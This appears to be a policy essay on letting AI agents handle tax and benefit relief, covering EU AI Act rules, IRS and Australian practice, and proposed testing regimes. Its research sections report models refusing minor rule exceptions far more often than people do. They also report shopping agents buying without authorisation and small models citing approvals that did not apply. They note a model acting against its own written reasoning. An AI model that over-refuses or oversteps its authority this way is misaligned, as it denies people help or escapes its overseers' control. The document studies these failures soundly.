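The high-risk category includes AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify a system that flags claims for a fraud check as high-risk even though an official takes over afterwards, because the flag can delay or suspend a payment. They also classify systems that rank applications for income support as high-risk, but not tools that only determine which official should receive a case.

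This means a referral desk could use software to send the widow's request to the bereavement team without the software being classed as high-risk, but software that decided whether her request to keep a benefit deserved a closer look probably would be. A tool that summarises documents can be exempt from the duties if the official must still review the relevant information. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission has set no timetable for adopting them, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte explains in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026).

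Tax is mostly outside the AI Act's high-risk category for public benefits and services. The Commission's draft excludes tax remission because it is not a benefit or service as such. The Act has a separate high-risk category for law enforcement, but its preamble states that this does not cover systems meant for administrative proceedings by tax authorities. Classification depends on how a system is used, not on which agency uses it, so AI that reclaimed Dutch childcare benefit would still be high-risk even though the tax authority runs the benefits office.

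The AI Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A simple averaging program like Robodebt's would probably not count as AI, so the act's oversight duty would not apply to it. Article 22 of the GDPR might still cover such a program, because it applies to any automated processing of personal data.

Neither law generally requires an agency to pause collection while someone waits for an official to review their case. A person with a right to human review could therefore lose part of their benefit before the review happens. National legislatures would have to require that pause by law.

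## What AI agents should be allowed to decide

A hundred officials would need four weeks to decide 24,000 requests for help. A hundred copies of an AI agent would read them all in four hours if each request took a minute. A manager with that backlog will be tempted to let the agent decide the requests as well as read them.

By late 2026, no tax or benefit agency in the United States or Australia seems to have gone that far, judging by what the agencies have published or told reporters.

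### How agencies use language models now

The IRS had 126 active AI projects in June 2025, up from ten in August 2022, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit for Congress. More than half were still in development, and many didn't involve language models. Taxpayers mostly encounter the ones that answer questions, which include eleven voice bots and two chatbots. People used these nearly 25 million times in the 2025 filing season. In compliance work, AI usually produces a risk score or a recommendation, and an official decides whether to audit.

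In the fraud pilot the IRS announced in November 2026, the agent does more of the preparation. In FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (2026), IRS official Jim Clifford says he wants the agent to read a taxpayer's reply, summarise it, build a case and hand it to an employee to decide. He said "making judgments" would always be up to people. The IRS plans to extend the tool to other areas if it works. Staff in the agency's legal, appeals and taxpayer advocate offices are also getting agents that analyse documents but don't make final decisions, according to Roetzel & Andress' *IRS to Implement New AI Programs in Review Processes*.

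The written policy is less strict than Clifford's promise. In a chapter of its staff manual from February 2026, the IRS (2026) tells employees not to use generative AI for "binding determinations or actions on taxpayer rights without proper oversight". The last three words mean this isn't an outright ban. The manual also requires a person to check AI output before using it in government business. The IRS presumes that AI is "high-impact" if it helps decide who keeps a benefit or whom to audit. High-impact systems need testing, an impact assessment and a way for people to appeal, although the Treasury's chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

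The IRS has not always documented that it follows such rules. The Treasury's inspector general found testing documents for only one of five AI projects, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says* (Glover, 2026) reports that the inspector general also wants the IRS to find a way to measure how accurate its debt collection chatbots are. Even a chatbot that makes no decisions can do harm, because a flood victim who is given the wrong deadline may pay months early or miss the real date.

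Services Australia is stricter. "We do not use AI to process claims," the agency states in its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*, and where AI assists with other work, a person makes the final decision. Its chief executive told senators that it had "no current plans to use AI" to decide who is entitled to payments, according to iTnews' *Services Australia refines public data to guide external AI use*. Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs (DVA) is trialling an AI tool to help its staff, but trained officials still decide claims.

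These promises apply only to AI, and ordinary software made most of Services Australia's debt decisions in 2021–22. Ordinary software is therefore allowed to decide that someone owes money and a language model isn't, even though only the language model can read a letter. The distinction makes some sense because people can inspect a fixed rule before they use it, though with Robodebt the people in charge ignored what their lawyers found.

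Pressure to let AI agents decide more will probably grow. TIGTA (2025) reports that Treasury leaders expect AI to make up for some of the IRS's staff cuts and increase tax collections.

### How models and people handled exceptions

The most relevant experiment is by DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*. They wrote ten short scenarios, each with a rule and a reason to break it, and made six versions of each that varied how badly the request broke the rule. In one scenario, a friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake but not to pay more than $10, and the cheapest flour costs between $10.01 and $25, depending on the version.

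In December 2024, 303 people in the United States answered yes or no to one randomly chosen version of each scenario and explained their answers, giving about 50 answers per combination. The researchers put the same questions to 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and compared how often people and models refused.

People usually overlooked small breaches but were stricter about large ones. If the flour cost one cent too much, 92.3 per cent would buy it. In another scenario, where a pizza chain delivers only within ten miles, 59.6 per cent would accept an order from 0.01 miles beyond the limit, but only 9.4 per cent would accept one from 15 miles beyond it.

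The models mostly refused, however small the breach was. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48. These included models that reason at length before answering.

In one scenario, a welfare counsellor can give a family food stamps today if its gross income is $150 a month or less. Otherwise, the benefits can take up to 45 days to arrive. When the family's income was $151, 79.1 per cent of people said they would provide the food stamps. The family would eventually get help either way, so the decision affects only how long it waits. The question was "Do you provide food stamps to this family?", without the word "today", so some people who answered yes might have meant the slower route.

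None of the 13 models dates from 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer ones, so the results are weak evidence about how rigid the best current models are. They are better evidence that an agency can't assume a model will bend a rule where most people would.

### Attempts to make models more flexible

The researchers first asked some models to apply an ethical theory, such as judging an action by its consequences. This made little difference, because the models used each theory to justify following the rule. GPT-4o, for example, argued that paying the extra cent could upset the friend.

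Asking a model to reason step by step helped slightly. The table shows the average gap between the model's refusal rate and people's, in percentage points.

| Model | Method | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No change | 45.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Step-by-step reasoning | 40.6 |
| GPT-4o | No change | 42.6 |
| GPT-4o | Training on people's yes or no answers | 29.3 |
| GPT-4o | Training on answers with explanations | 15.9 |
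| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No change | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Training on people's yes or no answers | 16.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Training on answers with explanations | 21.9 |

The big improvements came from fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on fifty people's explanations per scenario cut its gap by more than half. The model then almost always bought the flour that cost one cent too much, giving reasons such as "It's only a penny more". For Gemini, which had 303 examples per scenario, explanations worked slightly less well than plain answers, so it is unclear whether models need explanations or just enough examples.

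The training also carried over to scenarios the models had not trained on, where the average gap was 23.6 points for GPT-4o and 15.8 for Gemini. The models' answers also followed people's in distinguishing small breaches from large ones, so the models had not simply learned to say yes more often. But OpenAI's platform rejected the training data for half of the scenarios, including the one about food stamps, so GPT-4o never trained on a benefits case.

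Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, tried to get a similar effect without training the model. He instructed it to work out what the user wants, classify the rule as a "hard constraint" or a "soft guideline", compare the results of following and breaking it, then decide. GPT-4o gave the answer Khan considered right in 19 of 20 scenarios, compared with 16 without the instructions and 15 when he only asked it to think step by step.

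A difference of three scenarios could easily be due to chance, and Khan decided himself which answers were right. But the distinction between hard constraints and soft guidelines is useful for an agency. Khan treats legal limits as hard constraints, so his method should stop a model from waiving an income limit set by statute, if the model recognises it as a legal limit. The agency's date for sending a reminder may be only a soft guideline.

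### Why agreeing with most people is the wrong target

If the law sets the $150 limit and gives officials no discretion, an official who hands over the food stamps today is breaking the law, even though most people would do the same. An agency that trained a model to agree with most people would be automating unlawful payments.

Nobody told the people in the experiment whether the counsellor was allowed to make exceptions, and they had no training in benefits law. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals might keep closer to the rules. They also accept that rigidity may be better where exceptions have serious legal consequences or affect many other people, and both are true of benefits.

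Matching people's refusal rate would also mean treating identical cases differently. If 1,000 families each had an income of $151, a model that matched the rate perfectly would help 791 of them today and make the other 209 wait. This randomness mostly disappeared when the researchers set their fine-tuned models to always choose the most likely answer, because a model then nearly always refused a given request or never did, but a model set this way can't match a rate of 79.1 per cent.

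An agency should instead want the answer that a well-informed official could lawfully give, which is sometimes yes or no and sometimes "I have to ask my supervisor". The experiment had no category for that third answer. When GPT-4o declined to buy the flour and suggested telling the friend about the price, its response counted as a refusal. But asking the person who set the limit is roughly what an agency would want an agent to do.

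### Noticing, knowing and acting

To answer well in the food stamp case, an agent needs three separate abilities. It has to notice that the rule fits badly, because one extra dollar could make a family wait 45 days for food. It has to know who, if anyone, may depart from the rule. Then it has to act on that knowledge, for example by sending the case to that person the same day.

A yes-or-no test does not distinguish between these. GPT-4o noticed the problem, remarking that the flour was only one cent too expensive, but still refused. Training it to say yes more often would not teach it who has the power to make an exception.

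Recent research suggests that models can also act without permission. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tested sixteen models as shopping agents. The models bought items without asking in 39 to 87 per cent of cases where the person had not authorised them to do so. Adding a written policy for that person to the model's instructions lowered this rate for all sixteen, by 35 percentage points on average. It also made the models more hesitant, and the share of purchases they should have made automatically but didn't rose from 15 to 36 per cent.

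Perhaps models follow visible limits and otherwise go ahead, which would explain why they seem too strict in one experiment and too free in the other. The experiments differ in too many ways to confirm this. Even so, an agency would be wise to write down exactly what its agent may do rather than rely on the model to infer its authority.

Even then, the agent may not follow the rule. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), a model played a card game with a simple numerical rule for when to fold, call or raise. In 13.9 per cent of its decisions, it acted against the rule and the numbers it had just written down. An extra instruction cut this to 6.8 per cent, and such mistakes made up a much smaller share of another model's errors. Playing a card game is very different from deciding benefit claims, but the result is a reason not to treat a correct explanation in the agent's notes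 as proof that it acted correctly.

### Whether an agent should grant relief

Speed is the most obvious argument for letting an agent decide. After a flood, families could have an answer the same night instead of in four weeks. An agent can also help people who struggle with forms, since it could read a long, confused letter in almost any language and pick out the sentence about the flood. If its developers take care, it could treat similar cases more consistently than a hundred tired officials would.

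A fast decision on a waiver matters less once the agency has put debt recovery on hold. If the agency takes no money while a family waits, a waiver in four weeks is worth nearly as much as a waiver tonight. The family still worries about the outcome, but it can buy food and start repairs. Most of the benefit of a fast decision therefore comes from the hold, and a mistaken hold does less harm than a mistaken decision on the waiver.

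The main arguments against letting an AI agent waive rules in an emergency concern what happens when it is wrong. It might grant a waiver for an emergency that someone has invented. A convincing letter about a flood now takes seconds to write, and people may soon have their own AI agents write it. Australia's tax office and Services Australia are preparing for people to use such agents to reach government services, according to Information Age's *'Can you do my tax?'* (2026). If asking for a waiver has no downside and sometimes works, an agent acting for a debtor might ask every time.

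The agent could also invent facts itself. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) describes small models that correctly approved one item and then approved a similar one that their rules restricted. In some cases, the models cited a manager's approval that only the first item had. A benefit agency's agent might give one family relief that an official had approved only for its neighbour.

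Unequal treatment is harder to detect. The IRS manual warns staff that a language model may give different answers to the same question. A model may also favour people who write well or live in certain places. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues cite research by Jain and others in which models that reviewed home surveillance videos were more likely to recommend calling the police in minority neighbourhoods.

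Services Australia handled 468.5 million claims of all kinds in 2023–24, according to its *Automation and AI Strategy 2025-27* (2025). At that scale, an error that affected only one claim in 100,000 would still affect about 4,700 a year. Officials also make mistakes, but a hundred officials are unlikely to all start making the same new mistake at once, as an automated system can after a software update.

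How much these errors matter depends on what the agent can do. Suppose it wrongly grants 10 per cent of the 24,000 requests, and each person owes $2,000. If it can only place 14-day holds, the 2,400 mistakes cost the agency about $9,200 in interest at 5 per cent. If it can waive debts, they cost $4.8 million. And if it can refuse relief, 2,400 wrong refusals could lead the agency to deduct money from the benefits of families who have just lost their homes.

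### A limited power to hold and refer

These figures support a middle position in which the agent may place a short hold and refer the case to an official, but may not waive a debt, refuse a request or lift a hold.

Fixed rules can handle much of this without a language model. If someone ticks a box asking for more time, a fixed rule will place the hold more reliably than an agent would. The agent is useful when people don't ask so clearly. A mother who writes to explain a missing form might mention that her house burned down, without knowing that she could ask the agency to pause her debt. An agent could notice the fire, place a hold and tell an official, whereas a fixed rule would just process the form.

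When a person has asked for help, the hold should last until an official decides, as it would for any other request. A hold that the agent places on its own initiative should end after 14 days unless an official extends it or the person asks for help. The agency should tell the person about the hold and its end date on the first day. Because this kind of hold ends automatically, the agent never has to judge whether someone still deserves it.

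The limits should be in the software that the agent uses, not only in its instructions. Its account should let it place a hold, refer a case and write a note, but not change a balance, cancel a benefit or end a hold. Then even an agent that misremembers an approval or believes a forged letter can't waive anything. The agency also needs a statutory power to place these holds, as it does for any others.

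Every hold needs a record of what the agent read, which words it relied on, which model version it used and when it acted. The IRS manual requires staff to keep AI prompt logs for one year. A debt dispute can easily last longer, so an agency should keep the record at least until the debt and any appeal are resolved.

A hold is reversible only if an official can cancel it without lasting effects, such as extra interest or a pause that another collecting agency never lifts. People should also be able to end a hold themselves, for example if they want to keep paying, and an ordinary button is enough for that.

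A cautious agent with this limited power may refer too many cases, just as the shopping agents hesitated more when they had a written policy. If it sent another 12,000 cases to the hundred officials, their queue would grow by two weeks. The agency could limit the delay by letting short holds expire without a full review when the person needs nothing more. Officials may also trust the agent's summary too much, so they need the original letter.

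An agent that is too rigid is more dangerous, because its mistakes may go unnoticed. If it reads about the fire and does nothing, it has in effect refused to help the mother. The agency can limit this risk by telling the agent to place a hold whenever a letter mentions a death, serious illness, eviction, fire or flood, even if the agent doubts that the event affects the person's ability to pay. The agent also must not be able to close a request for help, so that any case it doesn't put on hold still reaches an official.

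The experiments used older models, but the argument for limiting the best current ones depends more on how much harm each kind of mistake does than on how often a model errs. Better models would be a good reason to let agents place longer holds or prepare more of the official's work, but they would not settle whether the law lets software use an official's discretion.

### Three cases

A café owner writes at 11 p.m. that a flood has destroyed her business and all her records. She owes $2,000, and the agency will take the first instalment in three days. Her home address is in the next town, which is not on the list of postcodes declared flooded.

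The agent notices the flood and the instalment, places a hold and refers the case. It can add the flood map for the café's address to the case, but it can't use a missing alert as a reason to do nothing. An official later confirms the flood with the local council and extends the hold by 90 days.

A family with an income of $151, one dollar over the limit, applies for food stamps. A hold would not help them, because the agency isn't collecting anything from them. They need money, and the agent has no power to pay it.

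The agent should start the ordinary claim at once, so that the 45 days begin, and send the case to an official the same day. It should point out that the family's income of $151 is one dollar over the limit and show where that figure came from. The official may find that it includes a payment that doesn't count as income. If the figure is right and the law gives the official no discretion, she has to refuse the faster payment, but she can look for other emergency help. If the law allows exceptions, she can weigh the case and pay that day.

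The hold-and-refer approach works less well for this family than for the café owner, because the wait harms them. If many families miss the limit by a few dollars, the legislature could let software make a small advance payment to anyone within, say, $25 of the limit. This fixed rule would treat every family at $151 alike.

**A hold that no longer seems necessary.** A family's debt is on hold after a flood. Six weeks later, the agent sees that $5,000 has arrived in the family's bank account. The day before, an official ended the hold on a neighbour's debt because the neighbour had gone back to work.

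An agent that could lift holds might conclude that this family can now afford to pay as well, or attach the neighbour's approval to the wrong file. An agent with the limited power can only write a note and refer the case. The official phones the family and learns that the $5,000 is an insurance payment for a new kitchen floor, so she leaves the hold in place.

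## Testing the system before and during a disaster

An agency can write a good emergency rule and find out only during a flood that its software doesn't apply it. The agency therefore needs to test the whole system before a disaster and keep checking it while real letters are going out.

The table lists the tests in order. Each test has a person who can block the release, and that person should not have a savings target that depends on the release going ahead.

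| Test | What the agency measures | Pass mark | Who can block release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the code against the law | Emergency provisions that have a matching rule and test case | All of them | The agency's chief lawyer |
| Replay a past disaster | Demands, deductions and cancellations in areas on hold | None | The head of internal audit |
| Run boundary cases | Cases with the right result | All of them | The official responsible for the emergency rule |
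| Hold a live drill | Time until every system and outside collector applies the hold | Before the next mailing or deduction | The agency's chief executive |
| Monitor real output | Demands in each mailing that are addressed to an area on hold | None | The official on duty, for each mailing |

The agency should repeat the first three tests whenever someone changes the law, the software or a model. A drill takes more effort, so holding one once a year, before the flood season, is probably enough.

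### Checking the code against the law

Testers should start with the statute rather than a staff manual, which may already contain mistakes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, recommends labelling each rule in the software with the section of the act it comes from. A lawyer can then check the act for sections that have no rule. The guide also recommends that agencies retest the system after every change, for as long as they use it.

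The software can go ahead where the law says an agency "must" do something, but where the law says "may", it should pass the test only if it stops and waits for an official, unless the law clearly allows the software to decide. That test would have caught the unlawful jobseeker cancellations, which both agencies' quality checks missed. The consulting firm Deloitte finished a wider review of the jobseeker system in June 2025. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that the review found that the software's logic did not match the intent of the law, and that nobody could give assurance about the system's decisions.

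The Ombudsman's guide isn't binding, and the Australian Government Architecture, a government website on technology standards, only "encourages" agencies to use it. Individual acts can impose binding duties. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), a law that authorises automated decisions will usually require the person in charge to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that an official could validly have made the same decisions, and to report on how the system operates. But "reasonable steps" doesn't specify how much testing is enough.

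Checking the code against the law won't reveal a misreading that the testers share. In 2023 the IRS believed the law required its early demands, so its software might well have passed such a check.

### Replaying a past disaster

A replay would have shown the IRS the consequences of its interpretation. In a replay, an agency makes a copy of its system that can't send anything and loads it with the agency's records as they stood the day before a past disaster. It then runs the software forward one day at a time and counts what the software would have done to people in the affected area.

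A replay of a past disaster should give the software each fact only on the day the agency learned it. If the president declared the disaster 80 days late, the software should receive the declaration 80 days late too. Otherwise, the replay tests how the system would perform if the government had acted on time.

It makes sense to replay 2023 with the old IRS software first. If that replay does not produce about 1.2 million early demands, it has left something out, and a result of zero from the new software would mean little.

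Testers should also count the benefits and refunds that a hold stops when they should continue, since those are failures too. The agency should replay at least one slow emergency as well as a flood, because an emergency such as a pandemic has no boundary on a map and can last for years.

### Ten boundary cases

Most software can handle a family that lives in the middle of a declared county and stays there. Mistakes are more likely when a family lives near the county line or moves.

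| Case | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Demand already queued | The software creates a letter on Monday, the government declares a disaster on Tuesday, and the post goes out on Wednesday | The agency pulls the letter |
| Backdated declaration | A declaration on 15 April applies from 10 March, and a demand went out on 1 April | The agency withdraws the demand, reverses interest and penalties, and returns any money it took |
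| Split postcode | The disaster boundary runs through a postcode | The software uses the exact address, and holds if it can't tell |
| Person who has moved | A family registers a motel outside the area as its address | The hold stays, because they lived in the area when the flood came |
| Overlapping disasters | A fire hold ends on 30 June and a flood hold on 31 August | The family stays on hold until 31 August |
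| Extension | An official renews a hold the day before it ends | No reminder goes out, and people get the new date |
| Second system or outside collector | Another agency is deducting money for the same debt | The other agency confirms that it has stopped |
| Failed data feed | The list of disaster areas arrives empty | The software keeps the last good list and sends no demands until someone checks |
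| False declaration | Someone enters a test disaster in the live system | A short hold may start, but no debt disappears, and nobody pays interest for the mistake |
| Restart | A 90-day hold ends | People get a warning, a new due date and no interest for the held period |

Some of these cases need several versions. The IRS identifies people in disaster areas by ZIP code. People affected by the disaster who live elsewhere have to phone, and staff then add the disaster to their accounts by hand, according to Procedurally Taxing's *TIGTA report recommends shortcutting deficiency procedures for returns claiming casualty loss deductions*. A tester should check that the next automatic update doesn't remove such a hold. Services Australia pauses family and childcare debts through separate mechanisms, so one test family there should owe both a family debt and an ordinary benefit debt.

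Address data can lead a system to miss people who qualify for relief and include people who don't. TIGTA examined the tax relief that the IRS gave people affected by the October 2023 attack on Israel. It found that the IRS had at first failed to put holds on 2,176 individual and 1,306 business accounts that qualified. The IRS had also mistakenly put holds on 10,550 individual accounts because it relied on a foreign country code, even though those people's address of record was in the United States.

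TIGTA told the IRS to remove the mistaken holds, find out why they had occurred and prevent more. This is a good standard for any error a test reveals, although people who have planned around a hold deserve some warning before they lose it.

The restart needs its own test, as a related audit shows. Accounting Today's *IRS had some problems with tax relief for former hostages* reports that the IRS wrongly gave some people its special marker for taxpayers held hostage abroad and failed to remove it from others after their release.

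Real families can also have two of these problems at once, such as when a declaration is backdated after they have moved. Ten cases make 45 pairs, and software can test them all overnight.

### A live drill

A drill tests the people as well as the software. The agency declares an imaginary flood in a few postcodes on an ordinary working day, and only the organisers know in advance. It uses made-up accounts in the live system so that no real family gets a confusing letter.

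They then time how long the hold takes to reach every system, including those of outside collectors. IRS disaster codes generally take 5 to 10 days to reach an account. If the next mailing goes out in three days, the agency has to speed up the codes or delay the mailing. The organisers should also ask the call centre when payment is due, and phone the official who can extend a hold, preferably making that call on a Sunday.

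The second half of the drill should assume that something has gone wrong. In its guide, the Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to plan for large-scale errors before they start using an automated system. Possible remedies range from suspending decisions to waiving debts for everyone affected. The Ombudsman also recommends being able to turn off part of a system and have trained staff decide cases by hand. A drill would show whether staff still know how to do this.

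Neither the IRS nor Services Australia seems to have published results from such a drill, so a typical agency's score is hard to estimate.

### When the agency releases something it did not test

In 2024, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, ran a pilot to find people who had moved abroad but still received child benefit. The Home Office matched claimants with airline records, and experienced HMRC staff excluded anyone who still seemed to have a UK job. HMRC then suspended payments to 3,656 people, and 61 per cent of them turned out to be ineligible.

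HMRC released a different version in August 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). HMRC had to use temporary staff and thought the employment check was too complicated for them, so it moved the check to the end of the process. People who had travelled to other European countries got an untested 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The travel data also covered five years instead of one. HMRC noticed this only after the release, partly because the share of claims with a match had stayed about the same.

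HMRC suspended child benefit for 23,794 people and later confirmed that 59 per cent were eligible. Some had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home across the land border with Ireland, so airline records made it look as if they had never returned. Staff rather than software suspended the payments, but any agency could make the same mistake with an automated system.

No senior official was responsible for the whole project. Operations staff, analysts and policy staff had agreed on the changes to the check and the letter at a workshop. Someone with the power to block the release could have asked which parts of it the pilot had tested. An agency should test a system again whenever it changes the letter, extends the data period or uses a less experienced team.

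HMRC could also have stopped sooner. It counted the ineligible claims it found and the money it saved, but had no direct measure of how claimants were coping. Its weekly figures, published by the National Audit Office, show that calls from claimants rose from 4 to 13 per cent of open enquiries between the weeks beginning 15 and 29 September. HMRC then opened about 14,600 more enquiries before stopping at the end of October. A rule that paused new cases once calls passed 10 per cent would have prevented many of these enquiries, although the right threshold is easy to choose in hindsight. The auditors recommended that HMRC monitor claimants' experience as well as its success in finding fraud and error.

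HMRC restarted in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week, checked all of them, and gave people a month to respond before it suspended anything. It later told a parliamentary committee that it had kept numbers low until it was sure the improvements worked. An agency can resume collection this way, but not start an emergency hold, because everyone in a flooded town needs the hold on the same day.

### Why 300 correct letters are not enough

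Suppose an agency is about to send 1.2 million letters, as many as the IRS sent to individuals in disaster areas in 2023. It checks 300 at random and finds nothing wrong. If the true share of wrong letters is $p$, the chance of this happening is

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

To find the highest error rate that the agency can't rule out with 95 per cent confidence, we set this chance to 5 per cent:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

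That is just under 1 per cent, so the mailing could still contain almost 12,000 wrong letters. To be equally confident that it contained no more than a dozen, the agency would have to check roughly a quarter of a million letters.

A small sample can miss errors when the error rate is low. TIGTA found that after the 2017 hurricanes, the IRS put holds on 68,635,299 of 68,733,105 eligible accounts correctly and on time, a success rate of more than 99.8 per cent. It did not do so for the other 97,806. A random sample of 300 eligible accounts would have had about a 65 per cent chance of including none of them.

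Errors also cluster. If someone forgets to enter a postcode that accounts for 5,000 of the 1.2 million letters, a sample of 300 letters has a 29 per cent chance of missing all 5,000.

A computer can easily compare every address with a list of disaster areas. Samples are still useful for questions that software can't answer well, such as whether a flood victim would understand the letter.

### Checking every mailing

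For each letter $i$ in a mailing of $n$ letters, let $d_i$ be 1 if the letter demands payment and 0 if it doesn't. Let $h_i$ be 1 if its address is in an area on hold and 0 otherwise. The number of wrongful demands is

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i h_i$$

and the mailing may leave only if $W = 0$. A letter that explains the hold doesn't count, because it demands nothing. If the agency still bills suspected fraudsters, or people who have asked for their bill, it should list those letters separately with the reason for each.

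The check has to take the addresses from the finished letters and the disaster areas from the official declaration. If it used the same postcode table as the debt software, a mistyped postcode in that table would cause the same error in both.

A broken check can also report zero, for example because the list of disaster areas was empty. The agency can guard against this by adding twelve fake demands addressed to the disaster area. Nobody should trust the result unless the check finds all twelve. The official on duty removes the fakes after the check.

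If the check finds a real error, the agency should hold the whole mailing until someone knows the cause. Even if the IRS had sent all 1.2 million of its letters in one mailing, a day's delay in collecting the $6.7 billion it demanded would have cost about $900,000 at 5 per cent interest.

The same check works for deductions, seized refunds and the lists that agencies send to outside collectors. For people who have moved, it needs to cover their address on the day of the disaster as well as their mailing address.

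### What a disaster does to a predictive model

A fixed rule does the same thing during a flood as on any other day, but a predictive model can perform worse during a flood without anyone changing it, because it was trained on data from people whose homes had not flooded.

*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) uses a standard classification of such changes into three kinds, and a flood can cause all of them. Many more people miss payments, so the model's inputs change (*covariate shift*). Fewer people pay after a reminder, so the outcomes change (*prior-probability shift*). A missed payment, which used to suggest that someone was unwilling to pay, now suggests that their home has flooded (*concept shift*).

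Suppose 100 people in a town miss a payment in a normal month, and 60 of them could afford to pay. A model trained on months like this recommends seizing money from all 100, and is wrong about 40. After a flood, 1,000 people miss a payment, and only 100 of them could afford to pay. If nothing else in the data reveals the flood, the model recommends 1,000 seizures and is wrong about 900.

The agency would soon notice that missed payments had risen tenfold, but it might take months to learn who could have paid. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reviews ways to monitor a model in the meantime and points out that checks on its inputs can't detect a change in what those inputs mean. Estimates based on the model's own confidence become less accurate during a disaster, when the agency most needs them.

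Measurements from the pandemic support this. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied models that give a set of possible answers, which should contain the right one a chosen share of the time. In eight tasks involving business records, three standard alarms for changed data went off on every task. But the strength of the alarm was only weakly correlated (at most 0.19) with the drop in how often the sets contained the right answer.

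Retraining the models every three months raised the share of sets with the right answer by 18.9 percentage points in one of the three worst tasks and 15.5 in another, but only from 0 to 2.2 per cent in the third. Once the researchers allowed for having tested three tasks, even the largest gain could have been chance. Results might differ for benefit claims, but an agency shouldn't count on retraining to fix a model during a disaster.

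Data can also change without harming a model's performance. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), the inputs in one dataset changed, and the fraud rate fell from 4.32 to 3.13 per cent before partly recovering. A model trained on older data showed no statistically significant loss of performance, apparently because the signs of fraud had stayed the same.

Models that estimate poverty from phone records may miss a sudden loss of income or food. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) compared such models' predictions with surveys in four countries. The correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 for an index of people's possessions, but only from −0.01 to 0.03 for income and from 0.04 to 0.17 for food security. A flood can take away a family's income and food overnight, while its phone records may still look like those of a comfortable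 household. With only one survey per country, the researchers could not test whether their models detect such changes.

Even without a disaster, these models become less accurate over time. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) describes a study from Burkina Faso in which a formula based on household characteristics was at first better than local communities at identifying the poor, but after a year the communities were better.

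An agency should test a model on data from the months after a past disaster and measure errors in the affected area separately, since a national average would hide 900 mistakes in one town. The model could pass if its error rate there is no higher than elsewhere. If it fails, or the agency has no such data, a fixed rule should block harsh actions in the disaster area whatever the model recommends. The agency should also label missed payments from that period so that the next model doesn't learn that flood victims are bad payers.

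### Paired tests for AI agents

Testing an AI agent is harder because testers may not have correct answers to check its output against. Ordinary tax software has the same problem because, according to *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022), working out the correct tax for every test case would be impractically expensive. Testers can instead compare two cases that differ slightly. In an example from *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025), two taxpayers are identical except that one is blind, and the software should calculate a lower tax for the blind taxpayer.

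The method also works for testing an agent that can place short holds. For example, a man writes to ask for more time to send a form but doesn't say why. In one version of his file, the government has declared a disaster where he lives, but someone forgot to enter his postcode. The agent should notice the declaration, place a hold and tell an official. In the other version, there is no declaration, and the agent should process the letter as usual.

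Suppose the agency tests 1,000 such pairs and gets these results:

| | Agent places a hold | Agent does not |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 970 | 30 wrongful refusals |
| No declaration | 40 wrongful grants | 960 |

The agent is right 96.5 per cent of the time, but that figure doesn't distinguish wrongful refusals from wrongful grants. At the earlier estimates of $300 of harm for each badly timed demand and less than $4 for each two-week hold, the 30 wrongful refusals cost families $9,000 and the 40 wrongful grants cost the agency less than $160. A sensible pass mark might allow wrongful refusals in 1 per cent of cases and wrongful grants in 5 per cent. This agent would fail that test, and the official in charge of casework should be able to block it.

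The agency has to count both wrongful refusals and cases put on hold, because an agent that put every case on hold would have no wrongful refusals but would overwhelm the officials who have to review each one. To pass, the agent must also waive no debts and change no balances, since its account shouldn't allow it to do either.

Other pairs should vary something that ought to make no difference, such as the writer's name, language or spelling. If the agent places a hold for a polished letter but not for a clumsy one with the same facts, one of the decisions is wrong, even if the testers don't know which. An agent that wrongly refuses both letters would pass this test, so the agency also needs some cases where lawyers have worked out the right answer.

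*An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* also recommends comparing more than two cases at once, which can reveal errors that pairwise comparisons miss. A tester could send the same letter on each day from a week before the declaration to a week after the hold ends. The agent's answer should change when the declaration appears and again when the hold ends, but not in between.

A language model can give different answers to the same letter, so testers should send each one several times. They should repeat the whole test whenever the supplier updates the model.

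### A scorecard for each disaster

After each disaster, the agency should publish a page of results. The most revealing figure is probably the time from the declaration to the last wrongful demand, because a single forgotten system can raise it. If the main software stops sending demands on the first day but an outside collector sends one on day 40, the figure is 40 days.

The last column shows how the IRS did in 2023, as far as the published figures allow.

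| Measure | Target | IRS, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from declaration until every eligible account is on hold | Before the next mailing | Not published |
| Wrongful demands | 0 | About 1.2 million to individuals and 108,000 to businesses |
| Time from declaration to the last wrongful demand | Less than a day | At least six weeks |
| Money people paid early after a wrongful demand | $0 | Up to $1.1 billion from individuals and $69.6 million from businesses |
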